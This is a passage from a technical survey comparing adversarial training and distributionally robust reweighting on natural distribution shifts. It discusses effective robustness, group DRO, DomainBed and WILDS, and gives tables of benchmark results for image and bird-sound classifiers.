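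Networks of ordinary width learn new features as they train, which a linear approximation does not capture. Reweighting examples early in training could in principle influence which features form, and the theorems neither establish nor rule out a lasting effect. They also do not apply to models that never come close to fitting their data, whether because the dataset is too large, the labels are too noisy or training is too short.

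Adversarial training falls outside the theory for a different reason. When the adversary alters an input, the gradient step adds a multiple of the altered input to $\theta$. The altered input may not be a linear combination of the original examples, so the solution may differ from the one that ERM finds.

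## Does adversarial training help on natural shifts?

Adversarial training prepares a model only for changes within the budget, and photographs of the same street at noon and at night differ by far more than any usual budget allows. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the model also does better on new photographs, sensors, weather or recordings. Researchers call a shift synthetic if they create it by altering existing images, and natural if the test images are unmodified but come from a different source.

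### Effective robustness

Accuracy on shifted data is a misleading measure of robustness, because a model that is better in general will usually be better there too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead compare each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Its effective robustness is

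$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy we would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. To estimate $\beta$, they fit a line through the results of many ordinary models, on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%.

Suppose that ordinary models with 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy on familiar photographs get 55%, 68% and 81% on new ones. A developer starts with the 80% model and tries two changes, a larger network and adversarial training:

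| Model | Familiar photographs | New photographs | Expected on new photographs | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Larger network | 90% | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Adversarially trained | 70% | 60% | 55% | +5 points |

The larger network has the highest accuracy on the new photographs and the smallest drop, but its accuracy there is only what its standard accuracy predicted. The adversarially trained network beat its prediction by 5 points, but it is 8 points less accurate on the new photographs than the starting model. Taori and colleagues call the margin over the prediction effective robustness and the change from the starting model relative robustness, and they want a useful method to improve both. Relative robustness matters more to someone choosing between two finished models, because users experience only accuracy, while effective robustness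 is more useful to a researcher looking for a technique that might improve a better network.

In this example, each point of standard accuracy corresponds to 1.3 points of accuracy on new photographs. A method that lowers standard accuracy by 10 points therefore needs 13 points of effective robustness to avoid losing accuracy on the new photographs.

### What 204 ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, under 213 test conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. For ordinary models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Most robustness techniques did not make a model's ImageNetV2 accuracy noticeably different from what this relationship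 predicted.

Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to the natural shift in ImageNetV2. Among models with a robustness technique or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise, and at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

The figures for one network, ResNet-50, show what adversarial training gained and lost. The budgets are the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255:

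| Training | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | −0.8 points | 41.6% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial, budget 4 | 62.4% | +0.5 points | 32.4% | about 60% |
| Adversarial, budget 8 | 47.9% | +1.4 points | 23.9% | 47.0% |

Adversarial training greatly improved resistance to attacks. It gained one or two points relative to the trend on ImageNetV2, but lowered standard accuracy by 14 or 28 points. The network with the larger budget did worse under attack than the one with the smaller budget, because the test attacks were mild and it already misclassified half of the unaltered images.

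Larger and more varied training data was the main exception to the pattern, but it helped only a little on ImageNetV2. A network trained on 300 million additional images had an effective robustness of 1.1 points, which cut its expected drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. When Taori and colleagues trained on random fractions of ImageNet, accuracy changed but effective robustness didn't, so the number of images is probably not what matters most. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites later work consistent with this, which traced CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data.

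### Video frames and paintings

On some natural shifts, the adversarially trained networks in the same collection did much better. One test takes a video frame, adds up to 20 neighboring frames that look almost identical to people, and counts the classifier as wrong if it errs on any of them. This closely resembles a pointwise attack, except that the small neighborhood contains real frames. The networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another.

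Even here, the loss in ordinary accuracy usually canceled the gain in robustness. On the worst frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version in the first dataset and 0.7 points less in the second. Their accuracy fell less between the first frame and the worst one, but it was already lower on the first frame.

Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Taori and colleagues report that one adversarially trained network with extra denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than the network without the intervention. If the network without the intervention was on the trend line, the loss of standard accuracy alone would have lowered accuracy on the renditions by about 17 points,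 so effective robustness had to exceed that for accuracy to improve at all. Some models with extra training data had even higher effective robustness, up to 29.1 points.

Adversarial training doesn't have to lower standard accuracy. AdvProp trains on both adversarial examples and ordinary images. The collection includes versions of EfficientNet-B6 with and without AdvProp that use the same automatic image augmentation. AdvProp raised standard accuracy from 84.1% to 84.8%, accuracy on corrupted images from 63.4% to 68.7%, and accuracy under attack from 34.3% to 50.7%. But effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by only 0.6 points, so adversarial training did not help substantially on every natural shift, even when standard accuracy didn't fall.

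### An adversary that invents new domains

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, adapted the penalized adversary of Sinha and colleagues. They penalized it for changing the network's last-hidden-layer representation of an image instead of the image's pixels. The adversary can then alter colors or backgrounds a great deal, as long as the representation stays much the same.

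Their algorithm alternates between training the network for a while and having the adversary alter the images. It then adds the altered copies to the training set. Each new round starts from the latest altered copies, so the images can drift farther from the originals, which also stay in the training set.

They trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other digit collections. These are the results after four rounds, at the price they used in most of their comparisons:

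| Test digits | ERM | Adversarial augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.3% | 33.5% |
| Digits on colored backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| Computer-generated digits (SYN) | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Postal digits (USPS) | 78.9% | 76.8% |

The method gained 3.5 to 5 points on the three distant collections and lost 2 on the postal digits. Its accuracy on house numbers was still only 33.5%, which is too low for almost any use. Volpi and colleagues attribute the loss on postal digits to their close similarity to MNIST, since the method generates hard examples that move away from the training data. They also found that penalizing changes in the representation worked better on unseen digits than penalizing changes in pixels.

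In a second experiment, a network labeled every pixel of computer-rendered street scenes. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, with 100 for a perfect match. When trained on a highway at night, ERM averaged 11.7 across five kinds of weather and light in a New York-like city, and the adversarial method averaged 20.5. In an old European town, ERM scored 14.5 and the adversarial method scored 23.0. But when trained on the New York-like city in spring, the adversarial method did worse than ERM, scoring 13.5 against 15.8 on the highway and 22.2 against 24.6 in the European town.

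Volpi and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on night scenes becomes strongly biased toward darkness and that worst-case training corrects this bias. Training on spring daylight scenes may create less bias to correct. They used the same distance penalty in every street-scene experiment without tuning it, so a better value might have avoided some of the drops in performance.

### Bird calls

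A more recent test uses BirdSet, a benchmark in which classifiers learn from clear recordings of individual birds, then identify species in continuous recordings from fixed field sensors. The field recordings come from different equipment and contain background noise and overlapping calls. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarial training of two networks on seven field datasets, with the same data augmentation for both kinds of training.

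Their adversary changed the spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. They used the TRADES loss, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's predictions differ between the original and altered inputs. The score, which has a maximum of 1, is the average precision for each species, averaged over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

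Adversarial training raised average scores from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a network that compares sounds with learned prototypes. On a dataset with heavy noise and overlapping calls, the two networks' scores rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.32. Where ordinary training already scored 0.68, the gain was at most 0.01. Training against a second adversary, designed to change the network's internal representation instead of raising its loss, gave smaller average gains of 0.01 and 0.03.

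Datasets with larger shifts tended to benefit more. The rank correlation between the estimated shift and the gain was 0.43 for the first adversary and 0.75 for the second. With only seven datasets, the correlation of 0.43 could easily be due to chance, and the correlation of 0.75 is borderline significant.

The method also perturbed the network's weights during training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from altering the sounds. Heinrich and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at a budget of 0.1. When they tested the networks with a ten-step attack designed to raise the loss, every network lost nearly all its performance at a budget of 0.05. Adversarial training was evidently more useful here for varying the training data than for protecting the networks against strong attacks.

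### Corruptions, and attacks on shifted images

The same separation appears in tests of image corruptions. PLAT, a method from *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), was among the leading entries on a public leaderboard for corrupted images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, compared it with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 in both cases. The shifted score is an average over corruptions and newly collected or redrawn images:

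| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% |

PLAT was far better on shifted images but had no resistance to the attack. The table compares two trained networks, so it can't show how much of PLAT's advantage came from its adversary.

An attacker may also alter images that were taken with a new camera or in bad weather. Li and colleagues studied this combination with 706 models, most of them adversarially trained. They attacked shifted images with the kind of attack the models had trained against. Accuracy was lower on these images than on attacked images from the original source, by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against infinity-norm attacks, 20 for CIFAR-10 models trained against 2-norm attacks and 27 for ImageNet models.

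The best CIFAR-10 model in the infinity-norm ranking dropped 26.3 points, from 70.7% to 44.4%, while the weakest model listed dropped 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.3%. One method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

For most shifts, robustness on the shifted images was linearly related to robustness on the original ones. Li and colleagues extended these lines to a hypothetical model that resists every attack on the original images. They predicted that under the shifts, it would resist 66% of infinity-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These predictions are rough because they extend the trend well beyond the best existing models, but they suggest that progress on the usual benchmark will not be enough by itself to make models robust under shifts.

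### Attacks that training did not include

An attacker can also choose a kind of change that the developer did not prepare for. Li and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models against six such attacks. Two limited the pixel changes, one with a larger infinity-norm budget and the other with a 2-norm budget. The other four recolored the image, warped it slightly, or limited changes by a perceptual distance, which is a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people.

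| Changes used in training | Standard accuracy | Infinity-norm attack, budget 8 | Two other norm-limited attacks | Recoloring, bending and perceptual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm, budget 8 | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| Recoloring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| Bending | 86.2% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Perceptual distance | 71.6% | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% |

Training against infinity-norm attacks transferred fairly well to the other norm-limited attacks and poorly to the rest. Perceptual training looks the most general, but two of the four attacks in the last column also use a perceptual distance, so they were not entirely new to the perceptually trained model. That column also includes recoloring and bending, yet training on either one still gave a low average.

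Across models, robustness to the trained attack predicted robustness to other norm-limited attacks well. But among CIFAR-10 models trained with the infinity norm, it barely predicted robustness to bending or to one of the perceptual attacks. A developer could therefore improve a model on the standard benchmark without making it more robust to these attacks.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalist++* that improving robustness to infinity-norm attacks typically reduces robustness to 2-norm attacks. This is compatible with the correlation above. Among models trained for one norm, those that resist it better also tend to resist the other norm better, but a model trained for the other norm may resist it better still.

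Most of these models were trained from random initial weights, but developers with little data usually fine-tune a pretrained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested that approach with 40 pretrained networks, six datasets, two adversarial losses and three ways of fine-tuning. It trained all 1,440 combinations against infinity-norm attacks with a budget of 4, then also tested them on 1-norm and 2-norm attacks and 11 kinds of corruption.

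Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best when the researchers updated the whole network for 50 passes through the data. With only five passes, or with only the last layer trainable, networks pretrained with adversarial training clearly did best. Adversarial pretraining can therefore save a lot of computation, but it isn't always the best starting point. The study used altered images throughout, so it doesn't show whether the same networks would do best on images from a new camera or a new hospital.

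### Which shifts benefit

Adversarial training helps most reliably when the shift resembles the changes made during training. Neighboring video frames, for example, differ by many small amounts, as do an image and its attacked copy. By contrast, fog and low contrast change large areas of an image smoothly. Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks less robust to changes in contrast. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that a 10-point gain in adversarial robustness on ordinary images brought a gain of only about 1 point in fog. Training directly on corruptions has a similar limit. ResNet-50s trained on one kind of corruption were mostly robust to that kind alone.

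Paintings and bird calls differ from the training data by much more than the perturbation budget, so resemblance to the training perturbations doesn't explain the gains on them. The gains may come from the features the network learns. Small perturbations can easily disrupt faint, fine-grained patterns, so a network trained to withstand them may rely more on larger structures, such as the outline of a dog, which survive in a painting. Heinrich and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks represent inputs in ways closer to human perception. But none of these experiments measured which features caused the gains, and the poor results in fog show that such features don't help everywhere.

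The gain also has to exceed the loss in ordinary accuracy. This is difficult on ImageNetV2 or the postal digits, where the shift is mild and an ordinary model already does fairly well. It is easier on renditions or noisy field recordings. Several methods try to reduce the loss. AdvProp and Volpi's method keep the original images in the training set. Wang and colleagues train separate copies of a network on ordinary and attacked images, periodically averaging their parameters and restarting each copy from the average.

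## Does reweighting help on shifts it was not trained for?

Adversarial training sometimes helps on shifts far larger than the perturbations it trains on. Reweighting is less likely to help in this way, because it never trains the model on inputs that are missing from the training data. Its performance depends mostly on how far the test distribution is from the ambiguity set.

### New proportions of known groups

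Group DRO prepares a model for every mixture of the training groups, so it should do well on a test with the same groups in new proportions. It did on CivilComments, one of the ten WILDS tests, in which a model has to flag toxic online comments. The score is the model's accuracy on the worst of several groups, which depend on the demographic identity a comment mentions. Koh and colleagues got 56.0% with ERM and 70.0% with group DRO, though ERM's average accuracy over all the test comments was 92.2%. Two methods designed for new domains reached about 66%, but only because the researchers' versions sampled the rare groups more often.

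*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) gives a cleaner case, with networks trained to tell low colored digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). In training, 80% of the low digits were red and 80% of the high digits were green, but in testing, 90% of the low digits were green and 90% of the high digits were red. A random quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that did not use color could be right at most about 75% of the time. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 3.4%, while Group DRO, with groups that combined label and color, scored 73.1%.

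### Changes inside a group

Suppose a tenth of the children in the hypothetical hospital are infants, and a model errs on 5% of older children and 40% of infants, so its error on children is 8.5%. Group DRO allows for any change in the share of patients who are children, but it treats the 8.5% as fixed. If 60% of the children at a new clinic are infants, the error on children rises to 26%, even though "children" was a group in training and the training data included infants.

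Jo and colleagues built three tests of this kind by changing only the rarest group. They rotated the red high digits by 90 degrees at test time. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in testing. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in testing.

Their remedy is a hierarchical ambiguity set, in which the adversary chooses the proportions of the groups and can also move the examples inside each group:

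$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_g \beta_g Q_g:\;\beta_g\ge0,\;\sum_g\beta_g=1,\;W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\epsilon_g\Big\}.$$

Here $P_g$ is the training distribution of group $g$. The distance is between the representations $z(x)$ that the network computes just before its last layer, so a small distance can correspond to a large change in pixels. An f-divergence ball around $P_g$ would not help, since none of the blond men in the training data wears glasses. The radius is $\epsilon_g=\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size. In Waterbirds, this makes the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land about eight times the radius for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

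By the argument that connected adversarial training with the $W_\infty$ ball, the worst case over this set is at most

$$\max_\beta\sum_g\beta_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\epsilon_g}\ell(\theta;z',y)\Big].$$

It may be lower, since some of the representations $z'$ belong to no real image. Training takes one gradient step to move each example's representation toward a higher loss, raises the weights of the groups with high losses, and then updates the network. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs:

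| Test | Group DRO, no shift | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical set, no shift | Hierarchical set, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, turned 90 degrees | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, waterfowl to seabirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, no glasses to glasses | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The unshifted Waterbirds figures use corrected labels, because the original dataset lists three species of landbird as waterbirds.

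Group DRO's accuracy at classifying hair color fell by almost 30 points on photographs of people wearing glasses, even though glasses have nothing to do with hair color. The hierarchical set recovered about 12 of those points. A version of last-layer retraining that used only the training data fell even lower, from 80.7% to 50.3%. The 12-point gain on CelebA is well outside the variation between runs, but it is probably based on few photographs, since the original test set has only 180 blond men and few of them wear glasses. On the digits, group DRO's runs varied by about 8 points, so the hierarchical set's 6-point advantage there could be due to chance.

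When Jo and colleagues dropped the groups and used a single Wasserstein ball around the whole training set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was much lower at every radius they tried. Loosely speaking, that adversary can add glasses to a photo of a blond man, but it can't make blond men more common in the data.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, tried a similar idea on a table of census data. The task was to predict which of 47,621 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They formed six groups from race and income. The mix of education levels was uniform in training but followed the real distribution in testing. Their adversary weights the groups as group DRO does. Like the adversary of Sinha and colleagues, it also alters individual records within each group, with a penalty per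 unit of movement.

| Training | Average over the six groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Priced movement, no groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Both | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Most of the improvement came from using groups. Letting the adversary move records added 5 points, about as much as the results varied between the ten runs. The gain looked larger when the researchers varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. In those tests, worst-group accuracy was around 40% to 45% for Group DRO and 60% to 63% for the combined method.

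This evidence is weaker than the CelebA result. Konti and colleagues give no group DRO score without the education shift, so we can't tell how much of group DRO's shortfall the shift caused. They also plot each method at its best-performing penalty. The combined method's results hardly changed as the penalty went from 0.0001 to 8. That is convenient for users, but it suggests that something other than the penalty, perhaps the fixed number of search steps, was limiting the adversary.

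### Attributes that training lacked

The glasses were missing from only one group in CelebA. The shift is harder when no training example has the attribute, such as when the test includes blue shapes but all the training shapes are red or yellow.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) included this case in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, which compares 26 methods using more than 100,000 trained models. They used five image datasets with labeled attributes and created three kinds of shift: an attribute was tied to the label in training but not in testing, some of its values were rare in training, or some were missing from training altogether. They also combined these shifts, for instance by tying an object's color to its shape while leaving out one background color, and ran the methods on three WILDS datasets, whose shifts are natural.

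The methods below all use a small network, ResNet-18. The "constructed" column averages over every kind and combination of shift. "Pretrained" networks had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Training | Constructed shifts, from scratch | Constructed shifts, pretrained | WILDS, from scratch | WILDS, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
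| Volpi's adversarial augmentation | 63.0% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| Random standard edits (RandAugment) | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |

Group DRO was within a point of ordinary training on the constructed shifts. On the WILDS datasets, it was worse when the network was trained from scratch and slightly better when it was pretrained. Random edits such as rotations and contrast changes helped more in three of the four columns, and pretraining helped much more than any choice of method. A larger network, a plain ResNet-50, scored 67.8% on the WILDS datasets after pretraining, more than group DRO did with the smaller one.

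Misleading correlations were the hardest shift, followed by missing values and then rare values. Combining shifts usually lowered accuracy further, but adding another shift to a misleading correlation made almost no difference. The constructed training sets were tiny, often only one or two hundred images, which favors any method that adds variety to the data.

Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps on one kind of shift tends to help on others, even those it wasn't designed for. This is some evidence against the view that robustness comes from specifying the right set of test distributions. Random edits correspond to no particular test distribution, yet they improved results on several kinds of shift. The most likely explanation is that they help the network learn better features in general, which reweighting does only weakly.

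### New domains

A new hospital or camera changes many things at once, and nobody can list them in advance. To use group DRO here, developers treat each training hospital as a group and train the model to minimize its loss on the group where that loss is highest. They hope that a model that does well at every known hospital will also do well at a new one.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) is the comparison that most later work refers to. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains, such as art, cartoons, photographs and sketches in PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried each of 14 algorithms with 20 random combinations of settings per left-out domain and ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models.

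The developer still has to choose one of the 20 models, and DomainBed compares three ways to do it. The first uses held-out images from the training domains. The second holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains. The third uses images from the hidden test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the third method as a valid benchmark, since a real developer would not have those images, but it shows how much a better way of choosing could improve results.

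| Source of the validation images | ERM, average of seven datasets | Group DRO, average | ERM, camera traps | Group DRO, camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 66.6% | 64.8% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| A held-out training domain | 63.2% | 62.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% |
| The hidden test domain | 68.7% | 67.9% | 53.0% | 52.4% |

Group DRO trails ERM on average in every row, but the results vary by dataset. On the camera-trap photographs, the better method changes twice from row to row, and on PACS group DRO loses by 1.1 points in the first row but wins by about half a point in the others. Some of this is noise, as the standard errors on the camera-trap photographs are between 1 and 2 points in the first two rows. The largest dataset, DomainNet, accounts for much of the average gap. Group DRO scores about 33% there and ERM about 41%, however the researchers chose the model. Without DomainNet,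 group DRO would be slightly ahead on average in the last two rows. Perhaps one of DomainNet's training domains is so difficult that group DRO gives it most of the weight, which helps little on the hidden domain.

ERM's average varies by 5.5 points between the rows, which is more than the gap between ERM and most other methods. Researchers who tuned a new method on the test domain and ERM on the training domains could therefore report a large gain for a method that is no better than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that well-tuned ERM beat the best published results on average, mostly because they used a larger network than some earlier papers had. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by almost 4 points.

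They also state that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, but one of their own results contradicts this. CORAL, which penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features, was 1.8 points ahead when they chose models with a held-out training domain. None of the improvements was statistically significant. Many of the algorithms also have settings that make them behave almost exactly like ERM, which makes a tie more likely.

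The WILDS results are less kind to group DRO. It won on CivilComments, where the groups stay the same, and lost on the other nine tests. The scores below are on different scales (accuracy for the first three), so only the comparison within a row means anything:

| Task | What is new at test time | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | Later years | 32.3 | 30.8 |
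| Tumors in tissue slides | Another hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Other laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Other cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Activity of molecules | Other molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 22.4 |

The tumor result varied by 6 or 7 points between runs, so the gap there means little, but the last three rows are clear losses. In the land-use task, only the years were new, yet group DRO lost the advantage it has on known groups. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that lower accuracy, and they left out several real ones that did no appreciable harm, such as some changes of city in driving videos. WILDS is therefore a poor guide to how often a new domain lowers accuracy.

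Results from DomainBed and WILDS support different ways of choosing a model. In DomainBed, validation images from the training domains gave better results than a held-out domain. In WILDS, a separate validation set from other domains, such as additional cameras, worked as well as or better than one from the training domains. The difference may come from the datasets. DomainBed's have only a handful of domains each, so setting one aside removes much of the variety in the training data, and sketches are a poor stand-in for photographs. The WILDS camera-trap data come from 323 cameras, and a few dozen of them resemble another few dozen fairly well.

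Later work has not overturned the ranking. *ERM++* (2023) describes a more careful method of ordinary training, which chooses the training length using held-out data and then retrains on all the data. This method beat the leading specialized methods by about 1% on five of the DomainBed datasets and needed far less computation for tuning. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), Yu, Li and colleagues still say that no existing algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM.

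The meaning of "new domain" has changed, because the web images used to pretrain networks already include sketches and cartoons. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* warns that such data may even include the test images, and builds training sets without the test styles to avoid this. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), information from the test data can leak into the results even under DomainBed's standard procedure.

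*Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) found that the best predictor of success was how closely the pretrained network already matched each image with the name of its class. Existing methods did extremely well on closely matched images, sometimes better than a model trained on the target domain itself. Images with a poor match remained difficult. High scores on the older benchmarks may therefore mainly show that the domain wasn't new to the network.

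### A changed relation between input and label

Sometimes a reweighting set does contain a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and it still doesn't help. Suppose again that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have flu and 30% have a cold, and that a new virus reverses these shares. Reaching the new distribution takes a chi-squared radius of about 0.38. If a developer uses that radius, the robust model still predicts "flu", for the reason that Hu and colleagues gave, and its worst-case error by the earlier formula is

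$$0.3+\sqrt{2\times0.38\times0.3\times0.7}\approx0.70.$$

After the reversal, the model errs on exactly 70% of these patients. The bound held, but ERM would have made the same predictions.

Training on several domains provides more information, because the relation between a feature and the label may already differ between them. DomainBed includes a colored-digit dataset in which color predicts the label to a different degree in each domain, and the correlation can reverse in the hidden domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. VREx penalizes differences between the training domains' losses.

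| Source of the validation images | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 51.5% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A held-out training domain | 36.7% | 36.8% | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| The hidden test domain | 57.8% | 61.1% | 67.7% | 67.0% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. When the researchers chose models using images from the hidden domain, IRM and VREx did far better than ERM, and group DRO gained about 3 points. Without those images, none of the four methods did much better than guessing. Choosing models on validation data in which color is a good clue will favor those that use color, even if the training method has produced better ones.

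Jo and colleagues tested group DRO on colored digits with the colors nearly swapped, and it reached 73.1% accuracy on the worst group. The difference comes mainly from how the groups are defined, as it did in the X-ray experiment of Alloula and colleagues. If color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in another, no mixture of the two domains can reverse that relationship, but reweighting groups defined by both label and color can.

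VREx comes from an attempt to handle larger shifts without color labels. Jo and colleagues explain that its inventors enlarged group DRO's set by letting some group weights be negative. In the example, a weight of 8 on the first domain and −7 on the second gives an agreement of $8\times0.8-7\times0.9=0.1$, which reverses the correlation. Weights that large also magnify errors in the estimated losses. If the estimate for each domain is off by half a percentage point, the combination can be off by 7.5 points.

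### Was it only the wrong set?

DRO guarantees a bound only over a stated set of distributions, so its defenders can reasonably say that most of these failures don't violate the guarantee. Group DRO failed on blond men with glasses because no mixture of its groups contains any. Jo and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by letting the adversary move examples within the groups. On the colored digits, changing the groups took the same method from useless to nearly as good as possible. ERM relies on an assumption too, that the test data will look like the training data, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can test that in advance either.

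This answer is correct, but if every failure counts against the set, no result could ever count against DRO. Developers have to choose a set to deploy DRO, so the useful question is whether the whole procedure, including that choice, beats ordinary training on shifts that nobody foresaw. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the same demand of domain-generalization algorithms and call one incomplete if it doesn't include a way to choose its settings.

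Enlarging the set of allowed test distributions is not enough by itself to help on new shifts. On the census data, training against an adversary that could move any record but ignored the groups left the worst group at 2.9%, below ERM. A larger set also makes the bound less informative, as in worst-case testing.

Jo and colleagues have a better way to choose the radius $\epsilon$. They arrange each group's training images along a line so that similar images are close together. They hold out the fifth at one end and then the fifth at the other, and keep the $\epsilon$ that does best on the rare group. For the waterbirds, one end had mostly long beaks and the other mostly short ones. The procedure uses no information about glasses, yet it recovered 12 of the 30 points that group DRO lost. This is the best evidence here that a DRO method can help with a shift its developer did not foresee. However,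 the model still lost 18 points, and the method needs group labels and assumes that the differences already present within a group resemble the ones to come.

After deployment, a developer may be unable to tell whether the new data lie outside the set, even though unlabeled data are usually plentiful by then. Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy from unlabeled data, for instance by using the model's confidence. Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most predicted accuracy well on synthetic corruptions such as blur but generally failed on natural shifts. A hospital with thousands of unlabeled X-rays from a new scanner may therefore be unable to tell from them how often its model is wrong.

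Labeled data from the new source help much more than reweighting. Koh and colleagues replaced some training examples with examples from the test distribution, keeping the training set about the same size. With ordinary training, this raised accuracy in the worst region of the land-use task from 32.3% to 48.6%, and accuracy on the cell images from 29.9% to 39.8%. Group DRO had lowered both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly say that someone who needs a classifier for cartoons would do best to collect and label a few.

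## Using both adversaries, and what language models show

An attacker who can alter images can usually also choose which images to attack. Adversarial training ignores that choice because it gives every training example the same weight. In *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 53.4% when attacks were spread evenly over the test images, but 19.8% when the attacker concentrated on the most vulnerable ones. Giving vulnerable images extra weight in training raised the lower figure to only 23.6%. As with ImageNet-A, some of the drop comes from selecting images on which the model fails.

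### Perturb first, then reweight

The two adversaries are easy to combine on paper. Let $\tilde\ell_i(\theta)$ be the highest loss that the adversary can cause by changing input $i$ within its budget. The adversary then reweights these perturbed losses, with a price $\lambda$ on the KL divergence from equal weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\Big\{\sum_i q_i\,\tilde\ell_i(\theta)-\lambda\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\Big\}.$$

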